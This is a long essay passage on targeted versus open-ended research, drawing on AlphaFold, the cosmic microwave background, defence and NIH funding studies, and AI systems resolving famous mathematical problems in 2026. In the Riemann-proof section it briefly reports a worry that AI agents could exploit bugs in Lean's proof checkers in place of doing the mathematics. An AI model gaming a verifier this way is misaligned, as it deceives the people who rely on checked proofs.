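In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 across all the targets. Its median was 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, so whether it reached 90 depends on which proteins count. But the best score on that class two years earlier had been about 60, and the organisers announced that the problem was largely solved for single proteins.

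The contest continued after this success. For the 2022 round, the organisers dropped some categories that had lost their purpose, such as refining a rough prediction, and added others, including the shapes of RNA and of proteins with small molecules attached. The new categories have been harder. In 2022 the best RNA predictions came from specialists using older methods, and in 2024 the assessors still found RNA predictions poor when no similar structure was known. CASP has come closer to ending for lack of money than because of its success. *Science* reported in 2025 that the contest's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

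AlphaFold 2 also proved useful for tasks it wasn't trained to do. It estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, and biologists soon noticed that the parts rated least reliable were often stretches of protein with no fixed shape. DeepMind had trained it on single chains, but shortly after the company released the code in 2021, users found that joining two proteins with an artificial link often produced a good prediction of how they fit together.

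AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not describe the steps by which the chain reaches it, and the score does not measure whether a method can explain those steps. Many biologists had considered them half of the problem. If the stated goal had been to explain protein folding, it would not have been met in 2020.

AlphaFold 2's history also partly supports Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones. Its designers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, mostly out of interest in those particular proteins. Attention, one of its central techniques, came from research on machine translation. CASP gave the field a way to recognise a solution, but much of the work that made the solution possible was done by people who weren't trying to win CASP.

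### Noise in an antenna

In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing a large horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey to measure faint radio waves from our galaxy. They first had to account for all the noise the antenna picked up. Radio astronomers express noise as a temperature, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Penzias and Wilson made this check at a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, where they expected almost no noise from beyond the atmosphere.

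*A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (1965) reports a temperature of 6.7 kelvins with the antenna pointed straight up. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 kelvins, and losses in the antenna and radiation from the ground together accounted for 0.9. That left 3.5 kelvins unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.0.

Penzias and Wilson treated the excess noise in their antenna as a fault. They pointed the antenna at New York City and found no sign that the city was the source. They put aluminium tape over the riveted joints, removed two pigeons and cleaned up the droppings. The tape and the cleaning made little difference, and the excess stayed the same in every direction and season.

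Other people at Bell Laboratories had seen it before. In 1961 Edward Ohm had added up the noise of the same antenna with a different receiver, and he too had found about three kelvins more than he expected:

| | Expected (K) | Measured (K) | Excess (K) | Uncertainty of the excess (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohm, antenna and receiver | 18.9 | 22.2 | 3.3 | about 3.7 |
| Penzias and Wilson, antenna only | 3.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

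The excess Ohm measured was smaller than his uncertainty, so he had no reason to pursue it. Penzias and Wilson could compare the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. This gave them a much narrower tolerance, and the same excess fell well outside it.

Penzias and Wilson still didn't know what the excess was. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, about 50 kilometres away, had worked out that a hot early universe should have left a faint glow of radio waves in every direction, and was building an instrument to look for it. A colleague put the two groups in touch. The excess was the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and Penzias and Wilson shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1978. Like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the excess was an error that only a theory from elsewhere could explain, but this time the theory already existed.

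Penzias and Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background by accident, but their research was not undirected. They had a target for the noise in their antenna and kept working because they had missed it, which is how a regulator behaves. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted the radiation in 1948, at about five kelvins, and hardly anyone had looked for it. But Dicke's group was looking for it deliberately, and two of its members published their own measurement in 1966. Without Penzias and Wilson, a targeted search would probably have found the radiation about a year later.

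### When an end point works

The genome and muon projects are the most favourable cases for bounded goals. In both, as in the Hubble telescope's Key Project, everyone agreed on how to measure progress and the planners knew the method in outline. The muon team could predict that Fermilab's beam would supply about 20 times as much data as Brookhaven's, and how much that would reduce the error.

Protein prediction fits less well, because in 1994 nobody had a method that could reach a score of 90. With an agreed measure, people could recognise success, but they couldn't predict how long it would take. A funder who had promised to pay until someone reached 90 would have paid for 26 years without knowing whether success was near.

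An agreed measure can leave out part of what people want. The genome project's coverage target left out 8% of the DNA, the muon experiment's target left out the theoretical prediction, and the protein score left out the folding process. The genome omission was deliberate and probably sensible. The muon team could hardly have set a target for the prediction, because other people produced it and their method changed while the experiment was running.

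The antenna case shows that a breached tolerance can start a discovery, but most unexplained discrepancies are presumably just errors. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Switzerland had arrived in Italy about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre. A researcher who investigates every breach will mostly find errors like this, and has to be willing to spend time and money on them.

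These cases can't show how often end points work, because all of them are famous successes and anyone could pick four failures instead. Stories about surprising discoveries have the same weakness, since people rarely retell the cases where an odd result had an ordinary cause. No one knows, also, what the same people would have found if they had spent the genome project's $2.7 billion on questions of their own choosing. Better evidence has to come from a sample of projects chosen without knowing their outcomes, or from tracing innovations systematically back to their sources.

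## What retrospective studies and grant records show about targeted research

Researchers have also traced innovations to their sources and grants to their results. Much of this work grew out of a dispute over targeted research, meaning research funded or assigned to reach a stated result.

In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British physicist J. D. Bernal argued that science was achieving far less than it could because nobody organised it around human needs, and he wanted society to plan it. In his best-known reply, "The Republic of Science" (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, who do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the pieces the others have just placed. A director who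 told everyone what to do, he argued, would reduce the group to what one person could achieve.

Polanyi opposes a central plan, but his argument leaves each person free to finish one part of the puzzle and stop. In the United States, the dispute was about public money. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two figures of the 1940s: Vannevar Bush, who held that medical progress often came from "remote and unexpected sources", and Senator Harley Kilgore, who wanted to tie federal funds to social and economic goals.

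### Where the ideas in weapons came from

In 1965 the US Defense Department ordered a study of whether its spending on research had paid off. For this study, Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that the previous generation of equipment had not used. Whenever a team found some, it asked the equipment's engineers where the idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until it reached the originator.

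The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. It classes 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Sherwin and Isenson, two of the people who ran the project, had published the main results in *Project Hindsight* (1967). They found that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events, and that only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

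Some of the details give some support to bounded goals. In 85% of cases, the people responsible for an advance had started with a fundamental problem and found their own solution, while in fewer than 5% someone had called them in to make another person's solution work. The most useful targets apparently specified the problem and left the method open.

A targeted project can miss its goal and still produce stepping stones to other technology, as the Air Force's Navaho missile did. Nobody knew which kind of guidance or engine would work, so its managers set specific goals but let engineers explore several approaches. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1957, before it entered service, but Hindsight's teams kept finding its technology in other weapons.

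### Five civilian innovations

Basic research had its own defenders in government. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was in effect their reply to Hindsight's early results. It traces five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, materials used in early computer memories
- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
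- matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them

The study concludes that all five originated in non-mission research, which it defines as work motivated by a search for knowledge, without special regard for its application. Such research accounted for about 70% of the key events and was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The study traces ferrites from work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, to their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Nobody studying crystals in 1895 could have been aiming at computer memory, as Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones would predict.

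### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What the study traced | 20 pieces of military equipment, mostly improvements on earlier ones | Five new civilian products and techniques |
| How far back it went | Mostly to 1945 | In some cases to the 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

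A rough calculation suggests that the time window, the usual explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. A 20-year window would drop 49 of the non-mission events and keep 21. Even if it kept all 30 other events, non-mission research would still account for 21 out of 51, or 41%.

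A long window also favours non-mission research. Before about 1940 the American armed forces paid for very little research and had almost no contact with universities. If few agencies were funding research for a purpose, most of the older events on any trail will come from non-mission research, whether or not that was the best way to produce them.

The choice of innovations probably matters at least as much. Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous generation of equipment, so it left out all the science that both generations shared. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the events Hindsight counted. It also doubts that anyone could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller, tougher amplifier without knowing the physics of electrons in solids. TRACES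 chose innovations that had not existed before, and two of its five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly research tools, so it is not very surprising that scientific curiosity played a large part in producing them. TRACES also stopped at each product's first introduction, which excludes the later engineering improvements that made up most of Hindsight's events.

The studies also defined their categories differently. Hindsight classed research as undirected unless it was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. TRACES classified research by motive, and each of its teams classified its own events. If a physicist studied crystals out of curiosity, on a grant from a navy programme on radar components, Hindsight would probably have classed the work as directed, while TRACES could easily have classed it as non-mission.

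It is also unclear how much weight each event should get. Hindsight weighted all events equally, on the grounds that a missile's computer needs good capacitors as well as transistors. That is reasonable for explaining why one missile works but less reasonable for judging research, because the transistor changed thousands of other products and a better way of welding a howitzer did not.

Both sponsors stood to gain from the findings. Hindsight found that about 95% of the knowledge in the weapons came from work that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly, and the department cited this to justify further requests for research money. The National Science Foundation exists largely to fund the kind of research whose value TRACES emphasised. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that an early draft of Hindsight had called the contribution of recent undirected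 science "very small". After the foundation and the White House science office raised concerns, the authors rewrote the passage to say that science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

Neither study shows which kind of research is the better investment, because both began with successes. Producing 0.3% of the events would be proportionate if undirected science had received 0.3% of the money, but very poor if it had received 10%. A fair comparison would also have to count the directed projects that led nowhere. Later work of this kind has the same limitation. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on studies of a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all of which had reached full production.

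The findings are easier to reconcile if they are read as being about different tasks. Targets seem to work well for improving something that already exists, while new kinds of product draw heavily on older research that was not done with those products in mind. The Hubble Key Project and the muon experiment count as improvements because both set out to measure a known quantity more precisely.

The delays that Hindsight recorded show a risk in regulating research by its usefulness. Directed science took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. A department that judged research by what it had contributed within ten years would cut undirected science to almost nothing. It would then detect no harm for at least another decade, by which time the people who could have done the work would have found other jobs.

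### Where medical grants lead

Grant records avoid the problem of starting with successes because they include projects that achieved little. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, labels each grant with categories such as a disease or a field of study. It does not label the papers that come out of the grants, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program to label them.

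The researchers gave the program 90% of the grant summaries with NIH's labels, so it could learn which words go with which category. Words common in one summary but rare in the others counted for more. They then tested it on the remaining 10%, where it scored 74% on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. After comparing 11 such methods, they used the best to label the papers from 90,962 grants, and called a category unexpected if a paper had it but the paper's grant did not.

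Suppose a grant has the labels "diabetes" and "nutrition", and one of its papers has "diabetes", "nutrition" and "kidney disease". The paper then has one unexpected category out of three. Over 1.25 million pairings of a grant with a paper, the results were:

| | All categories | After merging similar categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
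| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Mistakes by the program explain little of this. When Aslan and colleagues randomly removed "unexpected" labels at the rate the program wrongly assigns them, the 70% fell only to 66%. They also had two experts classify 38 pairs of grants and papers by hand, using a different list of diseases. The experts agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected, but they also found unexpected results in 4 of the 19 pairs it had marked as expected.

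However, "unexpected" here means only that a topic is missing from the grant's summary. Aslan and colleagues point out that the investigators may still have expected it. A diabetes researcher, for example, is unlikely to be surprised to end up writing about kidneys, which diabetes often damages.

Papers linked to more than one grant are another reason to think that the 70% overstates surprise. The 1.25 million pairings involve about 716,000 different papers, an average of 1.75 grants per paper. If a paper draws on a cancer grant and a diabetes grant, "cancer" may count as unexpected for the diabetes grant and "diabetes" for the cancer grant, even if the researchers planned to combine the two from the start.

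These figures partly support both sides of the old dispute. Most papers strayed at least a little from their grant's categories, as Bush would have predicted, but 87% shared at least one category with their grant, so money for a disease mostly produces research on that disease. The figures give less support to a stronger claim made in 1946 by C. J. Van Slyke, the first head of NIH's grants programme, that the bypaths of research often lead to more important findings than the roads they branch from. If he was right, we would expect unexpected categories to be more common among the most-cited papers, but the results changed by at most 1.4% among the top 10%, 5% and 1% of papers by citations.

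### Do set topics make research more predictable?

NIH awards some grants through calls on a narrowly defined topic and others in response to whatever investigators propose. The set-topic calls produced slightly more surprises, not fewer as we would expect if targets prevented them. After Aslan and colleagues adjusted for factors such as a grant's size, its number of categories and the institute that funded it, papers from set-topic calls were still about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category. The difference shrank to about 3 points when they also adjusted for the main types of grant.

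One possible reason is that NIH staff sometimes use these calls to support unusual work that would do badly in ordinary review. A call may also draw in people from other fields, who bring their own interests. Or the difference may be partly an artifact, because papers by large collaborations often acknowledge many grants, and the analysis adjusts for a grant's size and type but not for how many grants share a paper. The results are only correlations, so they are weak evidence that set topics encourage surprising work, though they are good evidence against a large effect in the other direction.

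Other signs of practical intent gave mixed results. Papers from disease-focused or clinical research grants had a smaller share of unexpected categories, which fits the traditional view that basic research strays further. These differences were also small, at about 1 to 4 percentage points.

So targeting a topic does not prevent surprise, but targeting a fixed end point still could. These grants offer little evidence on that, because few had a bounded goal like the genome project's. A call for research on Alzheimer's disease, for example, specifies a subject but not a result that would complete the work.

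Lehman and Stanley's goal-directed searches used the target to select which robots survived. NIH uses a topic to choose which researchers to fund, but no one discards a paper for falling outside that topic. When a target applies only at the start, researchers are free to follow whatever they find, and selection comes later, when they apply for more money.

### Who gets the next grant

NIH's standard research grant, the R01, runs for a few years, after which the investigator can apply to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. Since nobody agrees on what counts as risk in science, they measured it in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

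| What counted as risky | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupted earlier research instead of consolidating it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A move away from the investigator's previous work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| A topic unlike those that others in the field were studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

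On the first measure, the figures imply that the renewal rate fell from about 46% to about 37%. The drop was larger for inexperienced investigators and in newer areas of research. Novelty by itself was associated with a higher renewal rate, so reviewers seem to like new ideas but dislike uncertain ones.

Some penalty may be justified, since many risky projects fail because they were bad ideas, and a public funder has good reason to stop paying for those. All four measures also depend on how the first period turned out, so the analysis can't fully separate sound but risky projects from poor ones. But patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from safer grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the penalty is larger than it should be. The penalty may also be larger than they measured, because they could not see the risky proposals that NIH had rejected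 at the outset.

Short grants can discourage risky research even if reviewers have nothing against risk. Suppose a safe project yields one good result in each of two three-year periods, or two in total. A risky project yields nothing in the first period and has a 40% chance of yielding ten results in the second, so it yields four on average. A funder who waits six years should choose the risky project. A funder who requires a result every three years will end the risky project after three years and won't find out whether it would have succeeded.

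*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on NIH funding. Hughes appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient if their first results were poor. NIH funded projects with stated aims and was stricter about renewing them. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

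The Hughes investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than the least-cited of their earlier work. This makes it less likely that the institute had simply picked people who were about to do well, since such people should not have had more failures. But the appointment brought money, prestige, time and freedom together, and the study can't separate their effects, so it is only indirect evidence that stated aims do harm.

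These findings complicate the idea of science as a series of bounded projects, with people deciding after each one what comes next. An R01 is close to such a project, and funders penalise risk-taking when they make that decision. The Hughes appointments also had end points, so what a funder counts as success may matter more than whether a project is bounded. If a well-run project that finds nothing counts as finished, its leader has less to fear from trying something uncertain. But researchers will still compete to produce as many results as possible if only positive ones earn the next grant, even when each project is bounded.

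Researchers appear to feel constrained by grant agencies' demands. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a quick funding scheme, said they would change their research significantly without those constraints. Some wanted to take up new topics or test hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

### Crowding without a plan

Scientists can also converge on the same topics without being told to. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

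Across science as a whole, however, AI-assisted research covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than other research, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculating how widely groups of papers spread out. They explain that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data.

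Individual scientists chose those areas, not a planner. Each was presumably trying to publish good papers, and AI made that easiest where data were plentiful. The research agents in Station similarly drifted towards memory performance because it was easy to measure. So open-ended maximisation can also narrow a search when everyone maximises the same thing.

The 4.63% effect is modest, and scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Most of the papers also predate agents that plan their own research. Such agents could reduce the crowding, because they have no careers to protect and can work on neglected subjects, or worsen it, because thousands of copies of one model may all choose the same questions.

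A funder could pay for work on questions where data are scarce. This would be targeting of the kind Polanyi opposed, though its purpose would be to spread scientists out. NIH's records show no sign that calls for proposals on set topics make results more predictable. The funder would still have to judge which neglected areas deserve the money, since some are neglected because there is little to find.

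## Mathematics in 2026: what happened when a list of questions was answered

In 2026, AI systems and the people directing them resolved dozens of famous mathematical problems within months. Mathematics came close to having its best-known questions answered. Case histories and grant records can't show what a whole field does when that happens, because they follow single projects.

### Which problems fell

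The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* gives both their mathematical status and the institute's own label as of 23 November 2026:

| Problem | What it asks | Mathematical status | Institute's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops shrink to a point a sphere? | Yes: Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 | Solved |
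| Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros of a function that encodes the primes lie on one line? | Yes: Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved it in November 2026 | Active |
| Navier–Stokes | Can the equations of fluid flow break down? | Proposed solution, from OpenAI's agents in September 2026: yes, with an outside force | Active |
| Yang–Mills | Does a certain quantum theory exist mathematically, and does it have a "mass gap"? | OpenAI's AI proved existence in October 2026; the mass gap is open | Unsolved |
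| P versus NP | Is every problem with quickly checkable answers also quick to solve? | Open | Unsolved |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by equations come from simpler shapes of the same kind? | Open | Unsolved |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how many rational solutions some cubic equations have? | Open | Unsolved |

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 mentions no further solutions. According to MathWorld, in September the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled and said it would evaluate the solution under its prize rules.

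The Navier–Stokes result answers the question on the list without settling everything people wanted to know. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up". The official problem allows a proof of this for a fluid under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's construction uses such a force. It therefore doesn't determine whether the equations can also blow up without an outside force, which is arguably the more natural question.

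*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a better idea of the pace, with a much longer list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. AI systems and people, mostly working together, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in about six months. Mathematicians had resolved at most 31 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year, so the yearly pace rose at least 70-fold.

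Ranking problems by mentions makes it hard to pick ones that suit the argument. But it measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which isn't quite the same as how much depends on it, and it can only include questions that somebody has already asked. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI wasn't mostly disproving false conjectures, which takes only a single counterexample.

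### How the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, all have real part 1/2. In terms of prime numbers, it limits how far their count can stray from a standard estimate, li(x). If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln x / (8π)

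There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate of that count is off by less than 1.1 million.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error less tightly than the Riemann hypothesis does. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof combines well-known concepts in a surprising way, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones.

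Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced the full proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his account. The work built on an argument by Stepanov that had settled a similar problem for function fields, collections of functions that behave in some ways like ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on a function reaching zero several times over at one point, which has no obvious counterpart in whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the right setting for the real problem.

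Claude then went well beyond him by proposing to replace the missing property with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that an astounding amount of mathematics went into the argument, but he expected others to simplify it greatly.

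His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October and ends 41 days later with a more general theorem. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Even someone who had put the Riemann hypothesis on a finite list of questions could not have said when the list would be finished.

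### Seventeen million lines

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts its length at 250,000 pages. No person had read it all, and doing so at 20 pages a day would take about 34 years.

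The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
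4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why he built one of them. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked.

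These checks remove most of the small doubt that even a computer-checked proof leaves. The two communities declared full confidence after a day and stopped checking, whereas an agent rewarded only for certainty would have had a reason to continue.

### What mathematicians did next

Mathematicians kept working on the Riemann hypothesis after they knew it was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the first ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof roughly 58-fold, to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, then published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola, of Arizona State University, worked with Claude on a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to a version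 of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems.

About 90 people, with AI agents, also examined a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it assumes what it sets out to prove. Nobody could tell whether this argument worked just from knowing that the hypothesis is true.

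On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They would have had no reason to go if they had seen the hypothesis only as an item to cross off a list.

### Whether the question closed

The original yes-or-no question has closed, but much of the interest was never in the yes or no. Suppose mathematicians were already 95% confident that the hypothesis was true. By the formula for uncertainty in bits, the question then held only

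−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits

which is less than a coin toss. Counted this way, proving the most famous conjecture in mathematics taught people almost nothing.

It mattered that the answer was yes, because many other results depended on it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". All of these are now unconditional. The idea that answers raise new questions leaves out that one answer can also settle hundreds of others. However, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Much of this benefit may therefore have arrived in October.

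The main remaining question is why the hypothesis is true. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the announcement that nobody yet knew. People had wanted to know this before the proof, but the extension to other number systems is new work that the proof made possible.

### Whether good questions could run out

In September Terence Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned on social media that good open problems might become scarce. Anyone can produce endless problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of them would teach nobody anything. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. His warning is close to Peirce's view that the worth of new findings declines, but Tao is concerned about how fast AI is using up the good problems.

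Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic. In *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett quotes, they expect AI to help people ask good questions "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but says his views are older than that.) They may well be right, but the first weeks after the Riemann proof provide only weak support. The extensions so far are to neighbouring statements that mathematicians had already written down, and Alpöge had predicted one of these extensions in his note.

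The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems that mark the limits of knowledge. The list was never meant to measure progress by how many problems remained. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved", some because people rediscovered old solutions. If AI can solve the core problems too, the list will no longer mark those limits.

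Publishing a list of open problems may also have become less attractive. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste a problem into an AI model, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. If mathematicians respond by keeping their best problems private, a research programme that relies on shared lists will lose some of the people who write them.

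### What an answer is worth

Tao had argued in August, before any of the Millennium results of 2026, that mathematicians need to say what they want from solving problems. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) starts from a simple goal and repeatedly adds to it:

1. Solve as many unsolved problems as possible.
2. Verify the solutions.
3. Make sure that other mathematicians can understand them.
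4. Have the community digest and accept them.
5. Incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field.

Solving problems, the first goal, used to be a fair sign of progress on everything else, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique along the way and taught it to students, who used it elsewhere. Tao expects this link to weaken when AI pursues only solutions, because a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

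The Clay institute's reasons for making its list fit this account. It wanted the problems to focus a long struggle to understand mathematics, and it notes that serious progress on them has usually required innovations that reach far beyond the problem. A mathematician who worked for 20 years on the Riemann hypothesis without proving it could still serve that purpose. Such a list is valuable mainly for what people discover while working on it, so an AI system that produces only the answers may provide little of that value.

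Tao's first three goals contain the words "as many unsolved problems as possible", but the last two do not. That change seems right, because more proofs are not always better once digestion counts. Suppose AI produces 100 proofs a month and experts can digest ten. After a year, the backlog will be 1,080 proofs. A field could regulate this backlog, for instance by asking for no new proofs while more than 50 were waiting. Tao doesn't propose this, but wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof. Still, his account offers a better quantity to regulate than the number of open problems, since people can rarely reduce the backlog without learning something.

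He also proposes that mathematicians treat a proof as incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. By 21 November the Riemann proof had reached only the second of his stages. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already reported in September that these stages were starting to separate, as mathematicians used Lean as a time stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

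De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the purpose of a proof is to give people a reason to believe a statement without taking anyone's word for it. They say this requires mathematicians to be able to understand the proof and share its ideas, so a proof that nobody understands doesn't serve its purpose.

This seems too strong. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. They had to trust the checking software, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on one another for results outside their own fields. The proof established that the hypothesis is true, but it didn't give anyone the insight that proofs usually provide. That failing may be temporary, since a shorter version and several expositions appeared within days.

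Alpöge blames the available concepts. He says any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", so a long proof can be used to find better definitions. The rewriting is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because some of the reduction from 17 million lines to 300,000 may only have removed repetition in machine-written code. If better concepts exist, they should make the proof much shorter again and be useful on other problems. The result therefore doesn't resolve King's doubt about whether machines can invent concepts, since an AI system can apparently prove a very deep theorem without inventing the concepts that would make it simple.

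AI proofs can contain ideas that people recognise and value, though. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. OpenAI's October results used this trick, along with two papers that had developed it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Human mathematicians can now explore the link between these problems.

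The answer also remains useful despite all these objections. Nobody needs to look for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis any more, and anyone trying to explain why it is true can be sure that it is. An engineer or a number theorist who only needs the limit on the primes can use it without understanding the proof, as people already do with many theorems. The dispute is about whether answers are enough, and they clearly aren't for a mathematician who wants to understand numbers.

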